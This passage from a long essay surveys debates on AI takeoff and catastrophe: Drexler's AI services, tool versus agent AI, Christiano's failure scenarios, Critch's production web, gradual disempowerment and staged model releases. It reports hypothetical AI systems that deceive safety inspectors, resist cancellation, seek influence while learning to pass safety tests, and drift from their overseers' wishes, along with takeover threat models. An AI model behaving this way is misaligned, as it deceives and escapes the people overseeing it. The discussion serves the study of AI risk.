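A senior person at DeepMind had told Drexler that choosing the settings for a training run would require human judgement. DeepMind then published a paper in which a program chose them better than people did.

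In Drexler's account, AI services produce an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, but no AI rewrites itself. One service finds a better algorithm, others test it, and developers use it in the next version of every service. Drexler thought a self-improving agent would be harder to build, because it would need the same research abilities and its builders would also have to combine them in a single system that ran itself.

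Drexler did not expect AI development to be slow. He thought people should supervise what services do in the world but need not approve every improvement to the underlying algorithms. He warned that ordinary dangers such as failures, abuse and economic disruption might therefore arrive sooner than people expected.

### A tunnel built by services

Suppose a government wants a railway tunnel under a strait. In Drexler's model, it could divide the work like this:

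| Stage | What the services provide | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Traffic forecasts, and questions about budget, safety and noise | Whether to build, and how much to spend |
| Route | Twenty possible routes with costs and risks, and criticism from competing services | Which route to take |
| Design | Detailed drawings, and simulations of floods and fires | Whether the design is safe enough |
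| Construction | Control of the boring machines and orders for materials, within a fixed budget | Whether to go on if the rock is worse than forecast |
| Operation | Warnings of leaks, and proposals for repairs | Which repairs to make |

None of these services has the goal of getting the tunnel built. The one that compares routes completes its task when it delivers the comparison, even if the government cancels the project. A general agent told to complete the tunnel would have a reason to prevent the cancellation, and might treat inspectors and protesters as obstacles.

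Drexler suggested another safeguard, an AI that predicts what people would approve or disapprove of. Developers could train it on news, law, fiction and advice columns, and other services could consult it before proposing a plan. He also thought leaders would want to make the important decisions themselves. His example was a military commander who asks for several plans, each with a different balance of damage to the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion. AI might control fast tactics in battle, but the commander would have time to choose the strategy.

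In the discussion of Shah's summary, a reader, Wei Dai, pointed out that a planning service asked for a way to cure cancer might produce a plan that involves deceiving anyone who could stop it. The plan would be dangerous even though the service has a bounded task and finishes once it has written the plan. For the tunnel, the equivalent might be a plan to open on time by misleading the safety inspectors. People could reject such a plan if they read and understood it, but someone in a hurry could connect the planner directly to the services that carry plans out. Shah thought developers would find such faults more easily in a written plan than inside an opaque agent, though he could not fully explain why.

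### What remains for a decisive project to do

Drexler made several claims that weaken the case for a decisive project. He wrote that comprehensive services could arrive with "no technological discontinuities", so there may be no moment at which one team invents AGI. He expected superhuman services to exist before superhuman general agents, and he thought a well-prepared world with superhuman security services need not be vulnerable to a hostile agent built later. He also wrote that global control by a single AGI with the right values, which some supporters of a decisive project hoped for, presented several difficulties of its own.

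Two of Drexler's readers described how AI services could help guard against dangerous AI agents. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), imagined services that notice a rogue AI, plan how to stop it and design weapons to fight it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the ideas with Drexler, summarized them in Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). In Ngo's summary, services could make it much easier to prevent anyone from building an unbounded agent, through surveillance and better coordination, if governments had the will.

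Alexander also wrote that the services would not improve themselves, and that automating all of AI research would be an eccentric project nobody would choose first. Drexler held nearly the opposite view, and put automated research at the centre of his model. Someone who knew the report only from the review would expect a much slower process than Drexler did.

If Drexler was right, a decisive project loses much of its purpose, because the first general agent would appear in a world where many organisations had tools almost as powerful. Security services everywhere would have the job of stopping it, but they would need time to prepare. Drexler wrote of "unopposed preparation", a period in which defenders have superhuman services and nobody yet has a superhuman agent.

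Wei Dai asked why there should be a period with powerful services but no general agents. He argued that as soon as such services existed, someone could combine them into an agent or use them to design one. As far as he could tell, Drexler was assuming that general agents require conceptual breakthroughs and services don't. Shah suggested that Drexler would see little benefit in building an agent, because a collection of services could do just as much. Wei Dai replied that, if so, Drexler would not have needed to discuss special defences against agents at such length.

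Shah shared Drexler's intuition that long-term planning is unusually hard to build, but admitted he did not really know why. Another reader, Peter McCluskey, thought it plausible that responsible organisations would have comprehensive services well before anyone else had equally powerful AI, but still called this one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis. The objection is serious because defenders who have excellent tools but no head start may act too late.

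### One owner, many services

Drexler's model allows one owner to control all the services. He wrote that automated research was compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, that accelerating progress could concentrate capabilities, and that AI could provide decisive strategic advantages. Parts of his model favour large owners. He expected developers to collect data from every copy of a system and use it to improve the next version. A company with more self-driving cars on the road would therefore improve its cars faster, which could attract more customers.

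After Drexler's 2018 talk, someone asked him whether a state could take over the world using services alone. "Maybe so," he answered, but he thought it would be very risky when other states had comparable technology. Similarly, he said that an AI that tried to take over would have to overthrow the government of China at the first attempt, without knowing what surveillance or AI China had. Both answers assume that no one has a large lead, which is in dispute.

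Part of MIRI's 2017 plan would also still apply, because the deliberately limited AI it called for is similar to a group of Drexler's services. A project with a large enough lead could in principle use such services to perform a pivotal act, and its human leaders would choose the act.

Drexler considered human misuse a greater danger than AI with goals of its own. Alexander gave examples, from criminals and enemy armies to a social network that nobody can stop using. He connected these with Christiano's concern that AI will be better at tasks with a clear score, such as raising profits, than at vague ones, such as acting responsibly. If so, services would strengthen companies and states that pursue simple objectives at everyone else's expense, even if the software were safe.

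Drexler hoped that AI would make the world so productive that rival powers would gain more by sharing the benefits than by fighting over them. This would remove one motive for seeking a decisive advantage, but it would not reassure a government that feared its rivals were seeking one anyway.

### Tools and agents

The dispute over whether advanced AI has to be an agent is older than Drexler's report. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed that developers build "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Yudkowsky replied that such a tool would be about as difficult to specify and make safe as an agent. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong argued that if someone asks a tool for the best plan using their resources, the tool is one of those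 resources, so the best plan will probably give it something to do.

The writer Gwern made the fullest case against tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the case is economic. People use Google Maps to get somewhere, and most would prefer a car that took them there. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the process. If human checks take up half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the decision.

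This pressure grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a company needs 100 days to develop a product, and its directors spend five of them making decisions. A rival that hands these decisions to AI finishes only 5% sooner. If AI services do all the other work 100 times faster, the remaining 95 days shrink to about one, so the first company needs about six days and its rival needs about one.

Drexler answered that good decisions matter more than fast ones in strategy, and that people in charge will want to stay in charge. That is plausible as long as those people still improve the decisions. Gwern's example of people ceasing to do so was "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. Later, the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because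 the opposing team's human had made an error.

Ngo expected something similar in business. When a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep a human in the job, and the AI left in charge may have a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than the other threats people were discussing. Laws or fear of disaster might keep people in charge in some fields, but competition would work against these restraints, and nothing in the service model itself prevents AI from replacing people.

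Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. The skills an AI needs to choose actions also help it choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. An agent can do whatever a tool does by taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This implies that agency need not reduce ability, but leaves open how much it adds. OpenAI's GPT-3 gained broad abilities just by learning to predict text. However, Gwern noticed that it could also imitate agents very well, although nobody had trained it to act as an agent.

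### One system or many

Ngo agreed that AI services might replace people in most difficult mental work well before a single superhuman AGI existed, but he doubted that the services would stay ahead of such an AGI. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

To write his own essay, for example, he needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He did not see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People also use the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need similar abilities, it may be more efficient to combine them in one system that quickly learns new tasks. If the services remained separate, something would have to coordinate them. An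 overseer that could combine them for any purpose would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and a long time to work, so it might be the kind of agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

Shah had a similar doubt, because in image recognition and language, systems that learned a whole task at once had beaten systems built from separate parts. In an email to Shah, Drexler called the supposed advantage of unified agents an "illusion of simplicity". He meant that people who imagine an agent as a box forget how much machinery has to be inside. Shah still expected structured services to come first and more integrated systems to gradually replace them once developers had enough data and computing power. He was less sure that the integrated systems would have long-term goals.

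The development of language models soon supported Shah and Ngo's view on integration. Drexler reconsidered the report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its general picture still fitted AI well, but he had expected specialised systems, and a single model could now translate, write programs and answer legal questions. He acknowledged that this weakened his argument about the complexity of general systems. He now thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them. He believed language models had no goals of their own but could readily play the part of an AI that did, and he still expected people to be the main danger.

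General models also lower the cost of automating each additional job. If it costs $10 billion to train a model and $10 million to adapt it to a particular job, automating one job costs just over $10 billion, but automating a thousand costs $20 billion, or $20 million each. Few companies can afford to train such a model, but those that do can soon offer many services. Automation could therefore spread less gradually than if developers had to build a separate system for every task, and a handful of companies would own the models behind most services.

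### General models as services in 2026

In 2026 companies sell general models much as Drexler imagined, to millions of customers with different tasks. They release the models in fixed versions, and one version helps people build the next without rewriting itself. AI also does a growing share of AI research, as he predicted, but mostly through general models that write and test code and need less and less direction between steps.

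In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote that he had tried for years to get Claude's help in building a search tool for his website. This time Claude did the whole job in under an hour while he wrote an essay. It copied the site, downloaded the software, built the search system and made an interface for it. A year earlier it could do these steps separately but could not chain them together. This is one anecdote from someone whose company sells Claude, but it is consistent with the steady growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

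By Shah's definition, Claude provided a service, because Clark asked for one result and got it in a limited time. But one general model did all the work, and Clark only glanced at it occasionally. Nothing here corresponded to the human decisions that make the arrangement in the tunnel example safer than a single agent.

The time limit also becomes less of a safeguard as tasks get longer. If task length doubles every four months, an AI that can work for an hour today will manage eight hours in a year and 64 in two years. A task that lasts for months and has its own budget is still bounded, but it leaves plenty of time for the long-range planning and resource gathering that short tasks make pointless. An instruction to keep a company's software running, or to keep increasing its sales, has no natural end.

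Drexler was right that powerful AI could come from ordinary research without a self-rewriting agent, and that it would exist in many copies doing many jobs. Events have favoured his critics on specialisation, however, because a single general model can now do work that he expected to need many specialised systems. This does not restore the case for a decisive project, since several companies own such models and are only months apart. But it removes most of the head start that Drexler hoped defenders would have, because the same models provide the services and run the agents. Each improvement in the defenders' tools therefore also gives everyone else a more capable agent.

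## Failure in a world of many AI systems

The third premise of the case for a decisive project is that one actor can end the danger by stopping the others. This is easiest to believe if the first powerful AI appears suddenly in an otherwise ordinary world. Christiano and Drexler expected many people to be using powerful AI before any system could take over. If they were right, researchers who still feared a catastrophe needed a new account of how it would happen.

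### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Christiano (2019) gave the best-known account in *What failure looks like*, about a year after his essay on takeoff. He described two problems that would follow if researchers did not learn to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. He thought failure would probably look different from the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

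One problem is that AI will widen the gap between how well we achieve easily measured goals and how well we achieve others, because it can try far more strategies than people can. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help succeeded. An AI system that runs a police force could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors might try to change the world with their growing profits, while their AI advisers merely persuade them that they are succeeding.

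People would notice the early failures and choose better measures. But Christiano expected this work to become too complicated for them, so they would hand it to AI systems that also pursued something measurable. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a while. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

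Training may also produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Developers keep the systems that score well, and an influence-seeking system has good reason to score well because doing so gets it deployed. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. Testing for good behaviour might not help, since a system that seeks influence will learn to pass the tests.

Such systems would do useful work as long as people could recover from a widespread failure of automation, but would have less reason to behave once people could not. Christiano thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail and disrupt others, leaving people facing many powerful systems that they could not get rid of. He also imagined a version without a visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order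 and find that it has no effect.

None of these systems needs a lead over the others or has to conspire with them, because each responds to the same change in its situation. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared handing the world's work to AI to hiring 100 billion employees. He said that by then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the new workforce could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

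Christiano's account depends partly on the speed of takeoff, because it assumes that companies and governments deploy AI widely before the catastrophe. He wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the usual picture, and the same basic problems would arise inside one AI laboratory.

### Many developers and the production web

Both of Christiano's problems begin with AI that does not do what its users intend. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked whether solving that problem would be enough. They sorted research by the number of people and AI systems involved. In "single/single delegation", one person or organisation gives a task to one AI system. In "multi/multi delegation", many people with different interests rely on many systems that affect one another. Of the 29 research directions in the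 paper, 12 belong to the single/single case and four to the multi/multi case.

Critch and Krueger's central concept is "prepotence". A prepotent AI technology would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it. It could be one system or many. Critch and Krueger thought that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. If so, a project that tries to be first to AGI may be preparing for the wrong event. The hazardous social conditions they list include development races, economic displacement of people, and "enfeeblement", in which people become less capable as they rely on machines.

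In March 2021, Critch turned these concerns into a story called the production web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management software, which analyzes a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff for them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so firms in nearly every industry automate management.

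The most automated firms increasingly trade with one another, because they negotiate faster than firms run by people. Some supply materials, buildings and electricity, and others have robots that can make almost anything, so together they no longer need companies outside the network. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Because human-run banks are too slow, the automated firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they would have used for audits.

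Consumers get plenty of cheap goods throughout, so it is hard to prove harm in court. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies produce less and less for people, and they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

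Critch varied the story to show how little the details matter. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow faster, so the others relax their rules. Every version ends the same way, a pattern Critch called a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example was a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone can lead, and someone who stops to look at something will hurry to catch up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one person away.

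He also wrote a fast version, in which automated trading organisations go from their first release to covering the Earth with factories in little more than a year. He thought the danger did not require a slow takeoff. One reader suggested that a slower takeoff reduces both risks, but reduces the risk of catastrophe from a single AI much more than the risk from many. If so, people who became convinced of slow takeoff had reason to worry less overall but to give more of their attention to failures involving many systems.

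### What counts as a multipolar failure

A multipolar failure is a catastrophe caused by the interaction of many actors and AI systems rather than by one system's takeover. One test is whether the catastrophe would still happen if any single participant were removed.

| Catastrophe | Main cause | If one participant had been absent |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one system | An AI that gains control of the world | Without that AI, no takeover |
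| Misuse | Someone who uses AI to do harm | Without that person, no attack |
| War between AI-armed states | A government that decides to attack | Without that government, no war |
| Multipolar failure | Pressures that act on all participants | Others do the same thing, with the same result |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that gradual loss of control is unintentional, which also distinguishes it from misuse and a war of conquest.

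Some wars are harder to classify. In Critch's "flash war", two countries each install an AI system that watches for an attack and retaliates with everything it has. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone, although neither government decided to start it. Having people make the final decision would not help if they had orders to retaliate whenever the system reported an attack. The war would not have happened without either one of the countries, so the test in the table works poorly with only two participants. But the standoff between them caused the war, so it is a multipolar failure by the definition.

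Christiano's influence-seeking systems also fit the definition, but they disobey their owners. In a purer case, every system obeys and the outcome is still bad. Suppose that 100 companies share a reserve of groundwater, and each has an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. A company that pumps as much as it can earns an extra $10 million a year and causes $20 million of damage, which falls equally on all 100. It bears only $0.2 million of that damage, so it gains $9.8 million. If all 100 companies do this, each earns an extra $10 million but suffers $20 million of damage, leaving it $10 million worse off than if none had. Stopping one company would save each of the others just $0.2 million. An honest AI could explain this to its owner, who would still gain by pumping unless the others agreed to stop.

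Human extinction would require much more than this. In the discussion of the production web, Christiano asked why shareholders would end up with nothing if each company's AI was trying to benefit them. Critch answered with an example in which a company's board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to check the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without waiting for them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all companies slowed down, but they fail to agree on it. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment, and the kind of problem alignment research is meant to prevent.

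Carl Shulman, who studies AI and catastrophic risks, objected that a few governments could stop such a process. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for more than $54 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion. He argued that if these governments' AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them too, and that these governments have restrained companies for much less serious reasons. Critch was less confident. He put the chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% or less.

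The groundwater example shows that obedient AI does not prevent collective harm. For the harm to end in extinction, people must also fail to see it coming or fail to agree even when their lives depend on it. Critch made such a failure imaginable but did not show that it was likely. The example still shows that the third premise is incomplete, because nobody in it could remove the danger by stopping one rogue project.

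### Whether a decisive project would help

In Critch's production web scenario, a decisive project would have to recognise ordinary management software as the threat while customers were still delighted with it. If the project waited until the harm was obvious, it would have to shut down the systems that supplied everyone's food and electricity. Critch imagined that by then governments could not do this without a civil war.

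A victorious project could also suffer from Christiano's measurement problem. To govern the world's use of AI, the project's leaders would need AI systems to inspect, police and report. They would judge these systems largely by those reports, and no independent government would remain to show them if the reports were wrong.

However, the groundwater example also supports the opposite conclusion, because the harm comes from having many independent competitors, and a single authority could end it. If one owner controlled all 100 companies, it would bear the full $20 million of damage for every $10 million it earned, so it would stop pumping. With only two companies, each would bear half of the damage it caused, or $10 million, and gain nothing by pumping.

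Bostrom made a general argument of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or a mixed blessing, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from easily available materials. In another, many actors each have a reason to do a little damage, and the combined damage is devastating.

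Bostrom described the present world as "semi-anarchic" because states have only a limited ability to prevent crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that, for almost any weapon, someone would be willing to use it. He hypothesised that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves this condition. The most general remedies he considered were extremely effective policing, which would require intense surveillance, and strong global governance. He acknowledged that both could make tyranny worse.

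This argument for concentrated power does not depend on a sudden jump in AI, so Christiano's objections to fast takeoff do not weaken it. Multipolar failure is a reason to take it more seriously. But the argument supports any arrangement that can make everyone comply, which could be a treaty among the major powers. The case for giving this power to one AI project also depends on the claim that governments will not act in time.

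### Competing with unsafe AI

A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay gave another reason why a world of many AI systems could be more dangerous. Safety measures probably make an AI less capable. In a fast takeoff this might not matter much, because the first safe AI would only have to be strong enough to stop people from building an unsafe one, and its strongest opponents would be human. In a slow takeoff, a safe AI might have to compete with several superintelligent systems, some of them unsafe and already in use. Christiano agreed that neither situation was strictly easier. Some plans would work only in a slow takeoff and others only in a fast one, and he doubted that either kind would work well in a messier real world.

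In September 2019 he published a partial answer, *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a proof about two-player games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

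Christiano assumes that people can copy an unsafe AI's strategies in a similar way. Whatever the AI does to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with equal resources and safe AI can do something equivalent. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unsafe AI controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI. By symmetry, each of the 100 competitors would end up with 1% of the influence on average, so people would keep 99%. They would not have to know in advance what they wanted from the future, because they could gather resources that are useful for almost any purpose.

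If the assumption holds, humanity can survive some unsafe AI, and nobody has to stop every careless project. But Christiano listed many ways it could fail. The most important is that researchers may not learn to build safe AI that is as capable as unsafe AI. People then could not copy the unsafe AI's strategies. An AI could also threaten to kill everyone, and people might have no equivalent threat against a machine that does not need air or food. Some people may care little about the distant future, or hand their resources to an unsafe AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

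Wei Dai also argued that people make mistakes about how to reach their goals, and that an AI that defers to them will repeat those mistakes, while an unsafe AI can take advantage of them. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that follows the preferences people would have on reflection, such as a wish to stay in control of their companies. Wei Dai and others were unsure what this would mean when a person's present wishes conflicted with their reflective preferences.

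Even with equally capable AI, people have to spend some of their resources on living. Christiano discussed this handicap with Critch in 2021. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that its owner reinvests, then

change in a group's share of the world = (growth of the economy)^(*s*/*S* − 1),

where *s* is the share of income that the group reinvests and *S* is the average for the whole economy. Christiano's example was a person who reinvests 95% while the average is 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. By the formula it would fall by only about 31%, which strengthens his point. But someone who reinvests 50% would keep only about 1% of their original share. Christiano thought that even a comfortable and safe life for everyone would cost a very rich economy little. Critch worried more about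 the early years. If one country gained a small advantage by caring less about its people, its rivals might imitate it, and each step could be too small to provoke an agreement to stop.

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively concluded that many superintelligent AIs would be safer than one. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. With only one AI, humanity's chance of being safe is roughly 10%. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would be on humanity's side, and people might also form alliances with some of the others. With 20 AIs and independent chances, the probability that at least one shared human values would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. But the chances would probably not be independent, because companies use similar training methods and could make the same mistakes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also made an exception for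 lasting conflict among the AIs, in which people could die as bystanders.

They then asked when such a world would remain multipolar. In their simplest model, the first AI disempowers the second if

time to attack < lag + time to defend.

Suppose the first AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and the second is 15 days behind and needs three days to prepare a defence. The second AI is ready after 18 days and survives. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes six days to prepare, the second AI does not survive. The model assumes that takeoff takes the same time for every AI, so its length cancels out. A slow takeoff therefore keeps the world multipolar only if it also shortens the lag or makes attacks slower. Today's leading companies are only a few months apart, but an AI that could prepare a decisive attack in a few weeks could still end up without rivals.

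### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed account of the fear that humans could lose control step by step. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if AI improved only incrementally and no AI systems plotted to seize power. On this account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also influence them by being necessary. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever been able to do without people.

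About 60% of US output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies mostly produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work, by default the money goes elsewhere. Similarly, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that taxes their wages.

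Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. People could ask the state to protect their incomes, but AI companies would have more and more money to influence both the state and public opinion. As in the production web, firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose to firms that did not. Kulveit and colleagues also expected people and employers to stop investing in skills that AI might soon make worthless, so human alternatives could disappear before AI was able to replace them fully.

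"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%. Total wages still rise by about two thirds if output grows 20-fold, but fall by about a sixth if it grows only tenfold. Machines might also bid up the price of land and energy until many people could not afford necessities.

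Christiano's objections to the production web apply here too. People who own shares in AI companies would still have incomes, and AI that served them faithfully would help them keep their property. But people who have only wages would need the owners or the state to share with them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who lose their incomes may vote for bans or riot, and they will certainly buy less from the companies that pay for new chips. Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail, but they have no past case in which people became unnecessary to their own institutions. They also report that labour's share of American output has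 been remarkably stable for over a century, so their figures do not yet show the decline they fear.

If they are right, it is not enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the outcome. A decisive project could even bring that outcome about sooner. If one group had AI strong enough to overrule every government, it would no longer need anyone else as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and everyone else would depend on its good intentions.

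## Learning from weaker systems across many developers

The last premise of the case for a decisive project is that the critical system must be safe on the first try. People who expected gradual progress thought developers would get many tries.

People who expected slow takeoff reasoned that a weak AI system would fail in much the same ways as a strong one but do much less damage. Its developers could find the cause and fix it. Other developers would hear about the failure, and governments would notice the problem well before the most dangerous systems were built. The repaired system could then help people check its successor. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, in which two outsiders tried to reconstruct OpenAI's strategy, gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This approach relies on the hope that judging safety research is much easier than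 doing it, so that people could supervise AI systems that did most of the research. One reader doubted that people could still judge the results once AI was smarter than they were.

Developers can learn from weaker systems only if someone notices the failures and those failures resemble the ones later systems will have. Otherwise the fixes will not carry over. Developers also need time to understand what went wrong, and must be willing to take it. Continuous progress makes the resemblance more likely, but it does not guarantee that anyone will look for failures or pause to study them.

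The time developers have to learn from weaker systems can shrink quickly. Suppose a kind of failure first appears in AI that can do eight-hour tasks and would be catastrophic in AI that can do 1,000-hour tasks. Task length must double seven times to get from one to the other, which takes 28 months at one doubling every four months. If developers need four months for each round of noticing a failure, explaining it and fixing it, they have time for seven rounds. If AI then speeds up progress tenfold but developers learn only twice as fast, the seven doublings take less than three months and each round takes two months, so developers have time for only one round.

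Christiano gave a similar warning in his 2018 essay, writing that even a slow takeoff would be so quick that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance". Yudkowsky doubted that people would respond even with time to spare. In 2021 he pointed to Covid, which had arrived in fairly predictable waves. By then, rich countries had mostly secured their own vaccines and were not rushing to build more factories for everyone else.

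### The optimists of 2019

In August and September 2019, researchers at AI Impacts interviewed several people who were fairly optimistic that developers would make AI safe without a special effort by the people most worried about AI risk. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal 2020) reports that all of them seemed to expect AI to progress without a discontinuity, and that they were often optimistic because they believed developers would fix problems as they found them.

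Rohin Shah, who had summarized Drexler's work, put the most weight on this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave a very rough 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort. He expected AI systems to fail in lesser ways before they failed in fatal ones. As evidence that researchers respond to problems, he cited the large amount of fairness research that began once people noticed AI systems could be unfair. Companies kept using those systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the systems did more good than harm.

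Shah's optimism depended on how takeoff would go. In a summary of four of the interviews, he recalled giving a 70% chance of disaster if takeoff was discontinuous, though he found that world too confusing to have much confidence in the number. Taken literally, his two estimates imply at most a 14% chance of a discontinuous takeoff, since 0.14 × 0.7 is already about 10%.

Christiano thought that failing to align AI would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, though he called the number made up. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he based his relative optimism on several "saving throws", or chances to avoid harm. There might be no serious problem, or ordinary effort might be enough to deal with it. Researchers might solve it on paper in advance, which he gave at least a one-in-three chance. If all that failed, people might still choose not to build AI that would destroy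 what they value. If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of working, all would fail only about 6% of the time. But Christiano noted that they are not independent, because people too incompetent to solve the problem are also more likely to fail to coordinate. On the other hand, a little success in each could add up to enough.

The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave was less sure that the field would do the necessary work. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), he gave about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as MIRI thought and a 20–30% chance that developers would solve it by default. He thought safety research could make a difference in the remaining cases. He expected early signs of most failures, especially if people looked for them. But he thought AI researchers had become almost obsessed with flashy results and neglected reliability, and he noted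 that even aircraft engineers, who have very high standards, have accidents with new designs.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson instead advised people to save most of their effort on AI risk until concrete signs of trouble appeared, which he predicted would happen before it was too late. He compared working on the problem in 2019 to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or addiction to social media. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

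Bergal saw that the optimists and MIRI disagreed about how developers would behave as well as about AI itself. Shah expected developers to find the real cause of a fault, but Bergal's impression was that MIRI's researchers expected them to patch the system superficially and put it back into use. Judging these claims doesn't require much knowledge of AI, and she suggested that economists or sociologists might be better placed to do it. She proposed studying cases in which technologists had corrected software at the expense of short-term profits. A reader of Shah's summary agreed with MIRI about developers, describing a strong culture in machine learning of trying random fixes until something seems to work.

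### Releasing models in stages

If safety comes from many developers learning from many failures, then how they release their systems and what they tell one another matter a great deal. In 2019, OpenAI cautiously released GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent text. The company worried that people would misuse the larger versions, so in February it published only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), OpenAI released four sizes over nine months while its staff and outside partners studied the risks.

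OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company wanted to use what it learned from each model to decide what to do with the next. This is the gradualist argument on a small scale. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that delaying release also gave other people time to prepare for misuse and get used to language models.

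The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington also released their model Grover in steps, and the company Hugging Face withheld some of its language models. But OpenAI had been in touch with other researchers who had built models like GPT-2, so it could not have kept the technology from the world for long. Leaks could also defeat a staged release. In 2022 the company Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion over the internet and planned to release the model itself later, but somebody leaked the model after 12 days.

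Outside researchers may also hesitate to report bad news if the company decides who gets early access, because it could cut them off. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" therefore proposes that a neutral board choose the testers.

GPT-2 was too weak to cause a catastrophe, so its staged release showed little about whether lessons from one system apply to a far stronger one. It did show that a company was willing to delay a release by several months when it had little revenue to lose.

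### When rivals will be careful together

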